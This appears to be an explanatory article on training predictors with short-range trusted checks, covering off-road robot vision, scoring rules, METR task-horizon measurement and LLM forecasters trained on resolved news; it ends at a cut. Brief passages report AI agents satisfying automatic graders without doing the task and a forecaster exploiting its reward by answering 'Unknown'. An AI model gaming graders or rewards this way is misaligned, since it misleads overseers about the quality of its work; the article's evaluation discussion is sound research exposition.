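# Using a trusted short-range check to label predictions about distant or hard-to-check behaviour

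## What a short-range check can label, and why distant behaviour is hard to check

A driverless car can use a laser scanner to measure the shape of the ground and separate road from obstacles, but only over a short distance. The car's camera sees much further, but its image is a grid of colours with no labels showing which are road. Where both instruments cover the same nearby ground, the laser's results can serve as the correct answers from which a program learns what road looks like in the image. The program then classifies the distant ground that the laser cannot reach. According to *Self-supervised learning* (de Croon, 2017), this method helped Stanley, the car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, drive faster.

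The same arrangement is possible wherever people can reliably test only what is close, soon or easy but need to know about what is far, late or hard. A *trusted check* is a measurement or test that is reliable only at short range. A *far prediction* is about something the check cannot reach at the time of the prediction. The *learned predictor* is the model that trains on the check's results and then makes predictions beyond the check's range. Roboticists call the method self-supervised learning because the robot collects its own labels as it operates, so nobody has to label images by hand. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means training a model to fill in hidden parts of its data.) According to De Croon, the method is appealing in practice because the robot keeps its trusted sensor as a safeguard and the sensor supplies far more training data than human labellers could.

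### The problem in symbols

Van Hecke, de Croon and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent self-supervised learning principle*, put the method into three lines. Let x stand for all the sensor readings on board. One part of them, x_g, feeds a trusted function g, which returns the quantity of interest y. Another part, x_f, which may overlap with x_g, feeds a function f that the robot has to learn:

- g: x_g → y
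- f: x_f → ŷ
- f̂ = the f in F that minimises E[ l( f(x_f), g(x_g) ) ]

The loss l grows as the two outputs differ more. E is the average over the cases, F is the set of functions the learning method can represent, and f̂ is the function in F with the lowest average loss. In the car, x_g is the laser's measurements, x_f is the colours in the image, and y is "road" or "not road".

The third line compares f only with g. *Ground truth*, the actual state that a label should report, enters only through g, so f learns g's systematic errors too. Van Hecke and colleagues add that f may perform worse than g even where both are available, because the readings x_f may lack the information needed to work out y, or F may contain no function that can work it out from them. In some situations, f can also perform better than g.

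The average in the third line includes only cases where g returns an answer, so the far cases don't affect it. Two candidates for f that agree on all the nearby ground but disagree about every distant hillside therefore have exactly the same loss, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the right one. Confidence in the far answers has to come from a further assumption, usually that the far cases resemble the near ones in whatever respects matter to f.

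A small model from de Croon's paper puts numbers on what happens when they don't. A true value t varies around zero with variance σ_t², and the secondary sensor reads t plus noise of variance σ_f². With enough data from a trusted sensor that is right on average, the best linear function multiplies each secondary reading by

a = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_f²).

The multiplier a is below one because a large reading is partly noise, and the less t normally varies, the more of the reading is noise. Suppose a drone learns to estimate its height above or below some usual level while flying in a place where the height hardly changes, with σ_t² = 0.25 and σ_f² = 1. Then a is 0.2, and the expected squared error against the true height, (1 − a)²σ_t² + a²σ_f², is 0.20. De Croon does not move the function from one setting to another, but if the drone then flies where heights vary widely, with σ_t² = 6.25, the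 same formula gives an error of 4.04. A function trained in the second place would have used a multiplier of 0.86 and had an error of 0.86. The sensor is the same in both places and the labels were right on average, so the error rises only because the mix of heights has changed.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a predictor trained on and the cases people use it on. The drone's case is mild, since a given height still produces the same readings. The shift is worse when the relation itself changes, as when brown ground is dry track nearby but mud in the valley. A predictor can also cause the shift. Once the learned function steers, its small errors carry the machine into situations that its training never covered, where it makes larger errors. Van Hecke and colleagues call this "feedback-induced data bias" and set out to handle it on a drone learning to fly with one camera.

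### Distance, time and difficulty

For the car, "far" means physically distant, so the check becomes possible as the car drives on. Some seconds later, the laser reaches the ground that the camera had already recorded.

A forecast is hard to check because its outcome lies in the future. Nobody can check today whether a company will default on its debts within two years. The check is easy once the two years have passed, but the wait is long, and the resulting label concerns a prediction made under the conditions of two years before.

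Difficulty is a separate obstacle that neither driving nor waiting removes. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike (2024) describes the task as answering a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, which the judge usually cannot obtain. His examples include whether a statement is true and whether a long series of actions by an AI system harmed someone. He would not want to test for harm by letting events run their course. In 2024 he thought people could still answer most such questions, but he expected that to end.

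Leike also describes a way to get a label without judging the hard case, which is to deliberately insert a flaw into a copy of a piece of work of unknown quality. The flawed copy is very probably worse, so the original can be labelled the better of the two. He cautions that the choice of flaws matters a great deal and that natural ones are hard to produce. A judge trained on artificial flaws may miss the ones that occur in practice, which is another case of distribution shift.

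*Horizon* means how far a prediction or task reaches in distance, time or the number of steps that depend on one another. The dependence is essential. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares its typical long task to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, METR explains, because a thousand people could do one each.

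### Labels, rewards and scores

A *training label* is the correct answer for one example, such as that a patch is road or that a company defaulted. A *reward* is a number that grades what a system did but doesn't specify what it should have done. One trusted check can supply either. If it rains, "rain" is a label for yesterday's forecast, and a grade computed from the forecast and the rain is a reward. The difference matters most for systems that act, because they can sometimes raise the reward without doing the task well.

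Many predictions about distant behaviour are probabilities, and a single outcome can't show whether "80%" was right. With many forecasts, we can check *calibration*, which means that it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast of rain. Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful, because someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Calibration at one horizon also doesn't guarantee calibration at another.

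A *proper scoring rule* grades each forecast separately, in such a way that forecasters get their best expected grade by reporting what they really believe. The squared-error or Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Low is good in both. Here is a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 80% and considers stating something else:

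| Stated chance | Brier: rain | Brier: dry | Brier: expected | Log: rain | Log: dry | Log: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | **0.16** | 0.22 | 1.61 | **0.50** |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The expected columns weight rain at 0.8 and dry at 0.2. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The expected log score is also best when p equals q, but its penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. Scoring by the plain distance between p and o would reward exaggeration, because an honest forecast of 80% would receive an average penalty of 0.32, while a forecast of 100% would receive only 0.20.

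With a proper scoring rule, a check that returns only "yes" or "no" can train a predictor of probabilities. If g returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the loss is squared error, the ideal f gives, for each x_f, the share of cases with that x_f in which g returned 1. That share covers only the cases that g could check.

### Why long tasks for AI agents make it worse

An AI agent is a model that works on a task with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and an *agent run* is the full sequence of its actions and observations. A long run is usually far from what a short-range check covers, in both time and difficulty. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by rewarding solutions that a program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's observation that this training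 is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Agents produce too much work for people to check by reading all of it. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), citing OpenAI's own figures, reports that agents at the company now put in 5.7 eight-hour workdays (over 45 hours) per researcher per day, up from 0.5 workdays. More than two thirds of the researchers run at least four agents at once. The work needs checking because agents often fail. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that they succeed on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which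 looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

METR has to limit human review even in its own tests, because one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag the runs in which the agent may have satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task, and human reviewers then examine those runs.

Long tests are scarce as well. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. To find it, METR generally pays skilled people to do each task, averages the times of those who succeed, gives the agent six attempts at each task, and fits a curve of success against length. Fitting the curve requires both tasks the agent fails and tasks it completes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original calculation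 mostly took people eight hours or less. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

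More long tasks would help, but somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one and may fail. For tasks at which no human succeeded, METR used rough estimates of the length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that varying such choices changed the rate of growth by less than 10% in every case. The horizons themselves are less certain, and counting the failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using proper scoring rules to compare the fits, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are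 a factor of ten, so progress on short tasks can look like stronger evidence about long ones than it is.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's tests with tasks that have much longer estimated times and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models complete tasks about one working week long, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, models could complete tasks a working month long about eight months later, and testers would again need longer tasks.

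The shortage extends beyond long tasks to tasks that a program cannot grade, which METR's standard suite leaves out. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that in ordinary work people may disagree, even afterwards, about whether a job was done well. Success on gradable tasks seems to overstate success elsewhere. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of automatic. In the November tests, METR's researchers judged new evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those multiples probably overstate the effect of gradability. Naam adjusted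 the OpenAI figure himself, the benchmark horizons are extrapolations, and METR times people who are new to the task, who by his account may need up to ten times as long as a specialist. Dividing the multiples by ten would still leave a gap of three or four times.

### Routes from a near label to a far prediction

Some distant cases resemble nearby ones closely enough to take the same label, as distant road resembles the road within the laser's range. If an outcome will eventually become known, a forecaster can wait for it and then use it to label the earlier prediction. A forecaster can also chain together short forecasts, each of which can be checked early, to reach a distant date. A long task can combine short tasks with known answers, so that its answer follows from theirs. And if past records link an early measurement to a late result, the early measurement can serve as a statistical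 stand-in, or *surrogate outcome*, for the result that nobody can observe yet.

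## How robots label distant ground from nearby ground

Using nearby ground to label distant ground is called *near-to-far learning*. Its best-known early success came when the robot car Stanley won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 132-mile desert race. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, explain that limited power restricted the car's lasers to short range. A program combined the laser measurements with an estimate of the car's position to find a patch of drivable ground just ahead. It then modelled how that patch looked to the camera and added matching ground further away to the map the car used to plan its path.

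The colour model was a mixture of Gaussians, according to Hadsell's doctoral thesis, *Learning Long-Range Vision for an Offroad Robot* (2008). Such a model summarises the colours in the patch as a few clusters, each with an average and a spread, and a distant pixel counts as road if its colour fits one of them. The patch moved forward with the car, so the model could follow changes in the road surface.

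Hadsell writes that the distant labels were too unreliable to navigate by and were used only to adjust the car's speed. This limits the harm from a mistake. If the program takes a distant ditch for road, the car approaches too fast, but the lasers can still detect the ditch. Dahlkamp and colleagues concluded from the race logs that Stanley couldn't have driven fast enough to win without even this limited use of the labels. A road is a fairly easy case, though, because its appearance varies little.

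### Learning while driving across open country

In DARPA's next programme, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (2005–2008), robots had to drive where there was no road. Every team got the same robot, about a metre long with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second, and could change only the software. Each month, testers laid out a course on ground new to the teams, with a goal up to 200 metres away and generally out of sight.

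The robot had no laser, so the trusted check was stereo vision. A stereo program matches points in images from two side-by-side cameras and calculates each point's distance from how far it shifts between the images. The estimates become unreliable beyond 10 to 12 metres. A robot with stereo alone therefore can't reliably judge the ground beyond that range, and it enters dead ends that a person would notice in a photograph.

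In *Online Learning for Offroad Robots*, Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues (2007) set out to help a robot judge ground beyond the range where its sensors were reliable. The group kept improving the system for two more years.

The program first turns stereo measurements into labels. It fits a plane to the measured points and labels those near the plane as ground and the others as obstacles. Since open country is seldom flat, the version in Hadsell's thesis fits up to three planes and then looks for false obstacles. An area somewhat above the plane but very even is probably a hillside, and an uneven area that lies close to the plane on average may be tall grass, so the program treats both as passable. It also projects the obstacle points down onto the ground and marks the foot of an obstacle where many of them land together. These feet look distinctive, and the program can map them more accurately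 than treetops because they lie at ground level.

The next difficulty is that distant objects look smaller. A tree that is 100 pixels tall in the image at 5 metres is only 10 pixels tall at 50, so a classifier trained on the near tree may not recognise the far one. The program therefore cuts strips out of the image, each centred on an imaginary line across the ground at a chosen distance, and resizes them all to the same height. In the thesis version, the nearest strip covers 4 to 11 metres and is shrunk by a factor of 6.7, while the furthest starts at 112 metres and isn't shrunk. Shrinking the near strips removes fine detail that the distant ones lack. Stereo can't measure distances to the far strips, so the program calculates them by assuming that the ground plane continues. If the land rises or falls further on, these distances will be wrong.

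Once sizes are equalised, the classifier can use windows large enough to show context, such as grass below a rock and sky above it. Hadsell's windows are 25 by 12 pixels in three colour channels, or 900 numbers. A neural network reduces these to 100 *features*, numbers that summarise the patterns in the window. The team trained this network on recordings of earlier drives, and it stays fixed while a much simpler classifier learns on the robot.

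The 2007 system also trains on views from beyond stereo range. It stores each window under the coordinates of the ground it shows, whether or not stereo can label it yet. When the robot comes closer and stereo labels the spot, the program applies that label to the earlier views and trains on them. This gives the classifier real examples of how a bush looks from far away. In their conference slides, Hadsell and colleagues combine conflicting labels as proportions. If stereo has labelled a spot as obstacle three times and ground once, every view of it gets the label "75% obstacle". The method depends on knowing the robot's position, because an error can attach a bush's label to a picture of the track beside it. The slides list better position tracking as an urgent need.

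The classifier itself is a logistic regression. For a window with features x, it gives a class the probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where the weights w and the constant b are what it learns. After each example the weights change by η(p − q)x, where p is the probability from the stereo label and η sets the size of the step. The program makes one pass through its stored examples for every camera frame, and the whole cycle of labelling, training and classifying takes half a second. It also keeps pulling the weights towards default values learned from many kinds of terrain, which prevents a few odd frames from changing them too much.

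The robot stores examples of each class in a separate buffer. On an open lawn, stereo produces many ground labels and hardly any obstacle labels, and a classifier trained on those frames alone could score well by calling everything ground. The thesis version has five classes, from certain ground to certain obstacle, and holds up to 1,000 examples of each. It discards an example after about 20 cycles, or roughly ten seconds.

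The 2007 system detected obstacles and paths at 30 to 40 metres. *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving* (Hadsell, Ben and colleagues, 2009) reports a later range of 5 to more than 100 metres. The classifier's output for a given spot varies between frames, so the robot adds up its outputs over time on a map whose cells grow from 20 centimetres across near the robot to 25 metres across 200 metres away. Within five metres, the robot avoids obstacles using stereo alone, at 8 to 10 frames a second. As in Stanley, a wrong distant label can send the robot on a poor route but is much less likely to cause a collision.

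### Error rates and driving tests

Hadsell and colleagues first tested the classifier's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the stereo labels. The error was 52.23% with random weights and 32.06% with the default weights, and it fell to 15.14% when the classifier also learned as it drove. But the stereo labels end at about 12 metres, so these figures don't measure accuracy on more distant ground.

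For the thesis, a person marked the boundary of passable ground on 160 frames from 25 recorded drives. The best version of the system had an average error of 7.86%. With the classifier fixed at its default weights, the error was 12.64%.

The choice of features made a similar difference. Features from a network trained only on stereo labels gave an error of 12.36%, compared with 9.55% for features from a network trained to reconstruct unlabelled image patches. The best network first learned to give similar features to different views of the same spot, then trained briefly on stereo labels. Hadsell suspects that the stereo-only network did poorly because the hand-labelled frames were more varied than its training data. If so, features fitted closely to the nearby labels carry over less well to other ground.

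On most of the frames, the classifier was more accurate than the stereo labels that trained it. Van Hecke and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and Hadsell attributes it to the classifier smoothing out noise in the labels. Scattered errors push the classifier's weights in different directions and largely cancel, unlike a consistent error such as labelling every patch of tall grass an obstacle. Hadsell also notes that the person who marked the frames saw only the images, which may favour a classifier that also works from images.

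Even the hand-labelled test is a poor measure of error on the furthest ground. It averages the error over the image, and a few rows of pixels just below the horizon cover most of the distance. The error in those rows could be well above 7.86% without changing the average much.

The driving tests come closer to showing what the distant labels are worth. Hadsell ran the robot on four courses:

| Course | System | Time (s) | Distance (m) | Rescues |
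|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow path through scrub | Short-range | 321 | 271.9 | 3 |
| | Long-range | 155.5 | 166.8 | 0 |
| 2. Wide path past a dead end | Short-range | 196.1 | 207.5 | 1 |
| | Long-range | 142.2 | 165.1 | 0 |
| 3. Short path between clearings | Short-range | 123.7 | 122.9 | 0 |
| | Long-range | 108.7 | 113.8 | 0 |
| 4. Barrier of tall grass | Baseline | 503.8 | 479.2 | 1 |
| | Long-range | 254.2 | 314.0 | 0 |

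Over all four courses, the robot took 1.73 times as long without long-range vision. Long-range vision helped most where a wrong turn was hard to recover from. On the second course, the short-range robot turned straight into the dead end and got stuck in scrub until someone drove it out. On the third course, where both systems took similar paths, the difference was small.

Part of the gain on the first three courses may not come from learning. With long-range vision off, the robot detected obstacles only within 5 metres, although stereo can reach about 12. The fourth course is fairer in this respect, because the baseline software from Carnegie Mellon University used stereo out to 10 metres. With that software, the robot still drove right up to the grass and moved along its edge to find a way past, while the long-range system planned a route around it from far away. But the baseline also used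 different planning software, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distant labels either.

### What near and distant ground must have in common

A NASA program called *learning from stereo* uses the same method. The method assumes that the same classes of obstacle are typically present both within stereo range and beyond it, which is why Turmon, Tang and colleagues (2010) call it viable in *Predicting Long-Range Traversability from Short-Range Stereo-Derived Geometry*. Sometimes a single obstacle spans both ranges, as when a wall runs from the robot's side into the distance.

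For the labels to carry over, each class of ground must also look similar near and far after the program corrects for size. Both conditions have counterparts outside robotics. For example, a language model trained on easy problems can solve hard ones only if the hard ones require something it could learn from the easy ones.

Colour alone is often not enough to tell which class a patch of terrain belongs to. A track in deep shadow is still a track, but its colours no longer match those of the sunlit ground near the robot. In uniform terrain, a bush and the grass around it may be the same green, and more labels wouldn't help a colour model separate them. Hadsell's system handles shadows partly by evening out local brightness, and it handles uniform terrain by using shape and context.

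A different problem arises when a class of obstacle is absent nearby. Suppose the robot has met only grass and trees, and there is a pond ahead. None of the labels collected so far cover water, though the default weights may help if an earlier drive went past some. Otherwise, as Hadsell describes, the classifier may mislabel distant ground that is very unlike the ground nearby and correct itself only when the robot gets closer or meets something similar. By then, the robot may have chosen its route. The short memory adds to the risk because a class that was present a minute ago may have dropped out of the buffer. The slides of Hadsell and colleagues list erratic classification from poor short-term memory among the observed failures. The other failures listed are overexposed areas of the image and bad estimates of the ground plane.

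### Faster vehicles and labels from contact

According to *Learning-on-the-Drive* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a vehicle driving off-road at over 10 metres per second needs to recognise terrain more than 50 metres ahead. The lidar used in the study, a laser scanner, gives good measurements out to about 30 metres. Beyond that, its points are too sparse to distinguish a smooth trail from grass.

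Their system, ALTER, pairs each camera image with a lidar map that it completes a few seconds later, after the vehicle has driven on. It keeps the parts of the map within 30 metres of any point on the vehicle's path, before or after the image, and leaves out anything the camera couldn't have seen when it took the image. This labels pixels showing ground up to 100 metres away along the route, so ALTER, like the 2007 system, trains on real distant views. Ground far to either side of the route gets no labels, so predictions there still depend on its resemblance to labelled ground.

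The labels are also graded costs, not just "passable" or "blocked". Anything at least one metre tall gets a cost of 10, and everything else gets 6 − planarity + slope, where planarity measures how flat the surface is. A smooth trail therefore gets a lower cost than grass, which gets a lower cost than a tree.

Chen and colleagues tested ALTER on recorded drives, two in Pennsylvania forest and two in the dry yellow hills of California. For each test, they took a network trained in the other environment, adapted it for 45 seconds, and then tested it on 30 seconds of new images in which people had marked areas of low, medium and high cost. The score was *mean intersection over union*. For each class, this is the area where the prediction and hand label agree, divided by the area that either assigns to that class. The results are then averaged over the three classes, and a perfect score is 1.

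| Method | Pixels beyond 10 m | Upper half of image |
|---|---|---|
| ALTER | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ALTER without adaptation | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Adaptive colour-and-texture classifier | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Lidar alone | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| ALTER's own training labels | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The colour-and-texture classifier also learned from lidar labels, but it confused grass with trees of a similar colour. ALTER was more accurate than its training labels, as Hadsell's classifier had been. Adaptation helped most in the hills, where the forest-trained network scored only 0.26 on pixels beyond 10 metres in both drives. After 45 seconds of local labels, it scored 0.71 in one drive and 0.63 in the other. In one of the forest drives, adaptation raised the score only from 0.63 to 0.68.

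These scores don't separate out the ground beyond 30 metres, where lidar becomes unreliable. They also don't show whether ALTER would improve the vehicle's driving, because Chen and colleagues didn't let it steer.

ALTER partly tests whether new images resemble those it trained on. It keeps several versions of the final part of its network, each adapted to different surroundings, and compares the features of incoming images with those of each version's training images. If no version is close enough, or the closest has recently made large errors, the system falls back on lidar. When the researchers simulated a camera failure in one forest drive, ALTER scored 0.52, against 0.30 without this selection and 0.40 for lidar alone. However, because ALTER compares whole images, it could easily miss a single unfamiliar obstacle in an otherwise familiar scene.

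Other researchers use contact with the ground as the trusted check. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a person drives the robot around places it can cross, and a network with no earlier training on terrain learns from those places within a few minutes. *Wild visual navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reports less than five minutes of training in the field for forests, parks and grassland that the robot had not seen before. Contact has an even shorter range than stereo or lidar, and it labels only the ground that the robot crosses, so a robot that has walked only on grass has no label for the gravel beside it. Chen and colleagues point out that the 2023 system handles ground it has not crossed by estimating its own confidence, which may make it too cautious at first.

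## Waiting for the outcome and labelling the earlier prediction

Hadsell and colleagues' 2007 robot and ALTER both labelled earlier images of distant ground after driving closer. A forecaster can do the same by saving the inputs to a prediction and labelling them once the outcome is within range of the trusted check.

The label comes from the distant thing itself, so it is right whether or not distant ground resembles nearby ground. But the method still assumes that the cases where people will use the predictor, whose outcomes are still unknown, resemble the cases that have already had time to resolve.

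### Driving up to the obstacle

Nava, Guzzi and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a small wheeled robot in *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry*. Five infrared sensors on the robot's front detect obstacles within about 5 to 10 cm, depending on the obstacle's colour and size. Its camera has a longer range, but the images are harder to interpret. A neural network predicts, from a single camera frame, the reading each sensor would give if the robot moved straight ahead by 0 to 30 cm, in 1 cm steps. The network has 155 outputs, one for each of the five sensors at each of the 31 positions.

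To label a frame, a program searches the record of the drive for the moment when the robot was closest to each target position. It gets the robot's positions from *odometry*, a running estimate of how far and in which direction the robot has moved. Suppose the robot records a frame, rolls forward 10 cm, and its middle sensor then detects a box. The program labels the earlier frame "obstacle" for the middle sensor at 10 cm. Errors in odometry build up over time, so the program can limit its search to a short period around the frame. It accepts a match only if the robot came within a set tolerance of the target position, and otherwise marks the label as unknown.

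Many frames have some unknown labels, for example because the robot turned away after 12 cm. Nava and colleagues give each output j a mask m_j, which is 1 if its label is known and 0 if not, and train on the average squared error over the known labels:

loss = Σ m_j (ŷ_j − y_j)² / Σ m_j

The mask keeps unknown labels from affecting what the network learns. Filling the gaps with "no obstacle" instead would be dangerous, since a robot often turns away from a place because something is there. Even with the mask, places the robot never visits remain unlabelled.

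Unlike Hadsell's system, this one doesn't need to be given which patch of ground each part of the image shows. The network takes the whole image as input and has to learn how it relates to position, so the camera could be mounted at an unknown angle.

The robot collected its data unattended, spending about ten minutes in each of ten places. Whenever it met an obstacle, it backed away 30 cm and drove up again, in five slightly different directions, so it saw the same obstacle from the whole range of distances. The drives lasted 90 minutes in total and produced 50,000 training examples.

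Most of the labels are "no obstacle", which makes plain accuracy misleading, so Nava and colleagues report the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen frame with an obstacle higher than a randomly chosen frame without one. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, while one that guesses, or gives every frame the same score, has an AUC of 0.5.

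The researchers trained the network on eight of the places and tested it on the other two. The AUC was slightly lower at 0 to 2 cm than at 4 to 8 cm, because a very close obstacle fills the image and hides the floor. It then fell with distance, because distant obstacles are harder to make out in the network's small input images and there were fewer labels for the farther positions. Beyond 28 cm, where an obstacle lies above the top edge of the image, the AUC dropped to 0.5.

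The robot could still label positions at 29 and 30 cm by driving there, so a lack of labels doesn't explain the drop. Van Hecke and colleagues warn that the secondary readings may lack the necessary information, and here the frame didn't contain the answer. Waiting for the outcome improves the label but adds no information to the earlier frame. When the frame lacks that information, squared error is lowest if the network gives every frame the same score, the share of obstacles at that distance, and its AUC is then 0.5.

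The information can also be indirect. In a second experiment, run in simulation, a robot with three cameras learned to predict whether the floor was dark or bright at 289 points around it. A sensor under the robot supplied the labels as the robot drove over these points. The network learned to predict the floor colour at some points outside the view of all three cameras, including points up to two metres behind the robot. The dark and bright areas were large and smooth, so the visible floor was a good clue to the floor nearby. On a finely chequered floor, the visible part would have been useless as a clue, even though the labels would have been just as accurate.

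### Training forecasters on resolved events

In forecasting, the record is what someone could have known on a given date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, rebuild such records from news archives, so training doesn't have to wait for outcomes. They pick a past date, hide all later articles, and generate a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled after that date. The language model being trained gets only the earlier articles and states a probability. A separate language model, the resolver, then uses later articles to determine what happened.

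The resolver has no access to the forecasts, and training doesn't change it, so the forecasting model can't raise its score by influencing the resolver. The resolver can still mislabel questions, so Turtel and colleagues discard those it can't settle with high confidence. They also use only events that happened after the model's original training data ends. Otherwise the outcome might be in that data, and training would reward the model for recalling it rather than forecasting it.

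The reward is the log score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The model reasons through each question four times, giving a probability each time, and training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. Suppose the forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, with an average of −0.30. Subtracting that average gives −0.21, −0.06, +0.08 and +0.19, so training most strongly encourages the reasoning that led to 90%.

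When an event happens, training on that outcome pushes the model's forecast towards 100% equally hard whether the event was nearly certain or had a true probability of 70%. In the second case, only similar questions on which the event didn't happen can correct the push. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, therefore call single outcomes noisy labels. They add that some events, such as presidential elections, have few similar cases, and that long training on outcomes can drive a model's forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which probably means the model is no longer weighing the evidence properly.

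Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions. They tested it on 500 more questions of the same kind and 293 questions written by people for the forecasting website Metaculus. All the test forecasts started later than the training forecasts. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better in every column.

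| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Median of seven forecasts by the same model | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |

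The improvement is large, but the untrained model was hardly better than answering "50%" to every question, which Lee and colleagues note gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Much of the gain could also have come from better calibration alone. Turtel and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. Shifting the forecasts in each group so that their average matched the share of events that happened would lower the Brier score by the average squared gap between the two. The untrained model's average gap on Metaculus was 0.2175, so its score would fall by at least 0.2175², or 0.047, to about 0.20, without any better understanding of the events. This calculation uses hindsight, and with only 293 questions some of the gap is chance, but it suggests that training may have corrected the model's overconfidence more than it improved its understanding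 of the world.

The authors all work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the data-generation platform they link to, so they have an interest in the method's success. They have released the model and training data, so others can check the result. A more serious limitation here is that the questions had horizons of only days to several weeks, and the paper does not break down the results by horizon. If the model improved a great deal on questions a few days ahead but hardly at all on those a month ahead, the averages would not show it.

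In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, OpenForecaster8B, on about ten times as many questions. A language model wrote up to three questions about each of some 248,000 news articles, and 52,183 questions remained after filtering. Each question requires a short answer, such as the name of the next prime minister of Ukraine, and a probability that the answer is right.

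Each question comes from an article that already reports the answer, so the wording can reveal it. More than 40% of the questions selected for editing contained the answer. In a trial, training on questions with these leaks left in made the model worse at forecasting. Turtel and colleagues reduce this risk by generating their questions only from earlier news.

When a version of the Brier score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned very little. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster8B had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

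The tested models' scores fell gradually from May to August, which Chandak and colleagues expected because forecasting should get harder further into the future. But whatever the month, the supplied news could run up to one month before a question's resolution date. The decline therefore shows how forecasts change as the model's own knowledge gets older, and provides little evidence about forecasts made many months ahead.

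The outcomes of the long-range questions, which ran as far as 2028, were not yet known, so Chandak and colleagues could only test whether the model's answers were consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities that something will happen and that it won't should add up to 100%. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but the overall figures in the appendix are 15% and 4%. On the check that the two probabilities add up to 100%, violations rose by 46% and 37% after training.

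Perfectly consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A model that gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening passes the check even if the event never happens. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between consistency and forecasting performance. This is some reason for optimism, but researchers can measure the correlation only on questions that have already resolved.

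### The longest possible wait

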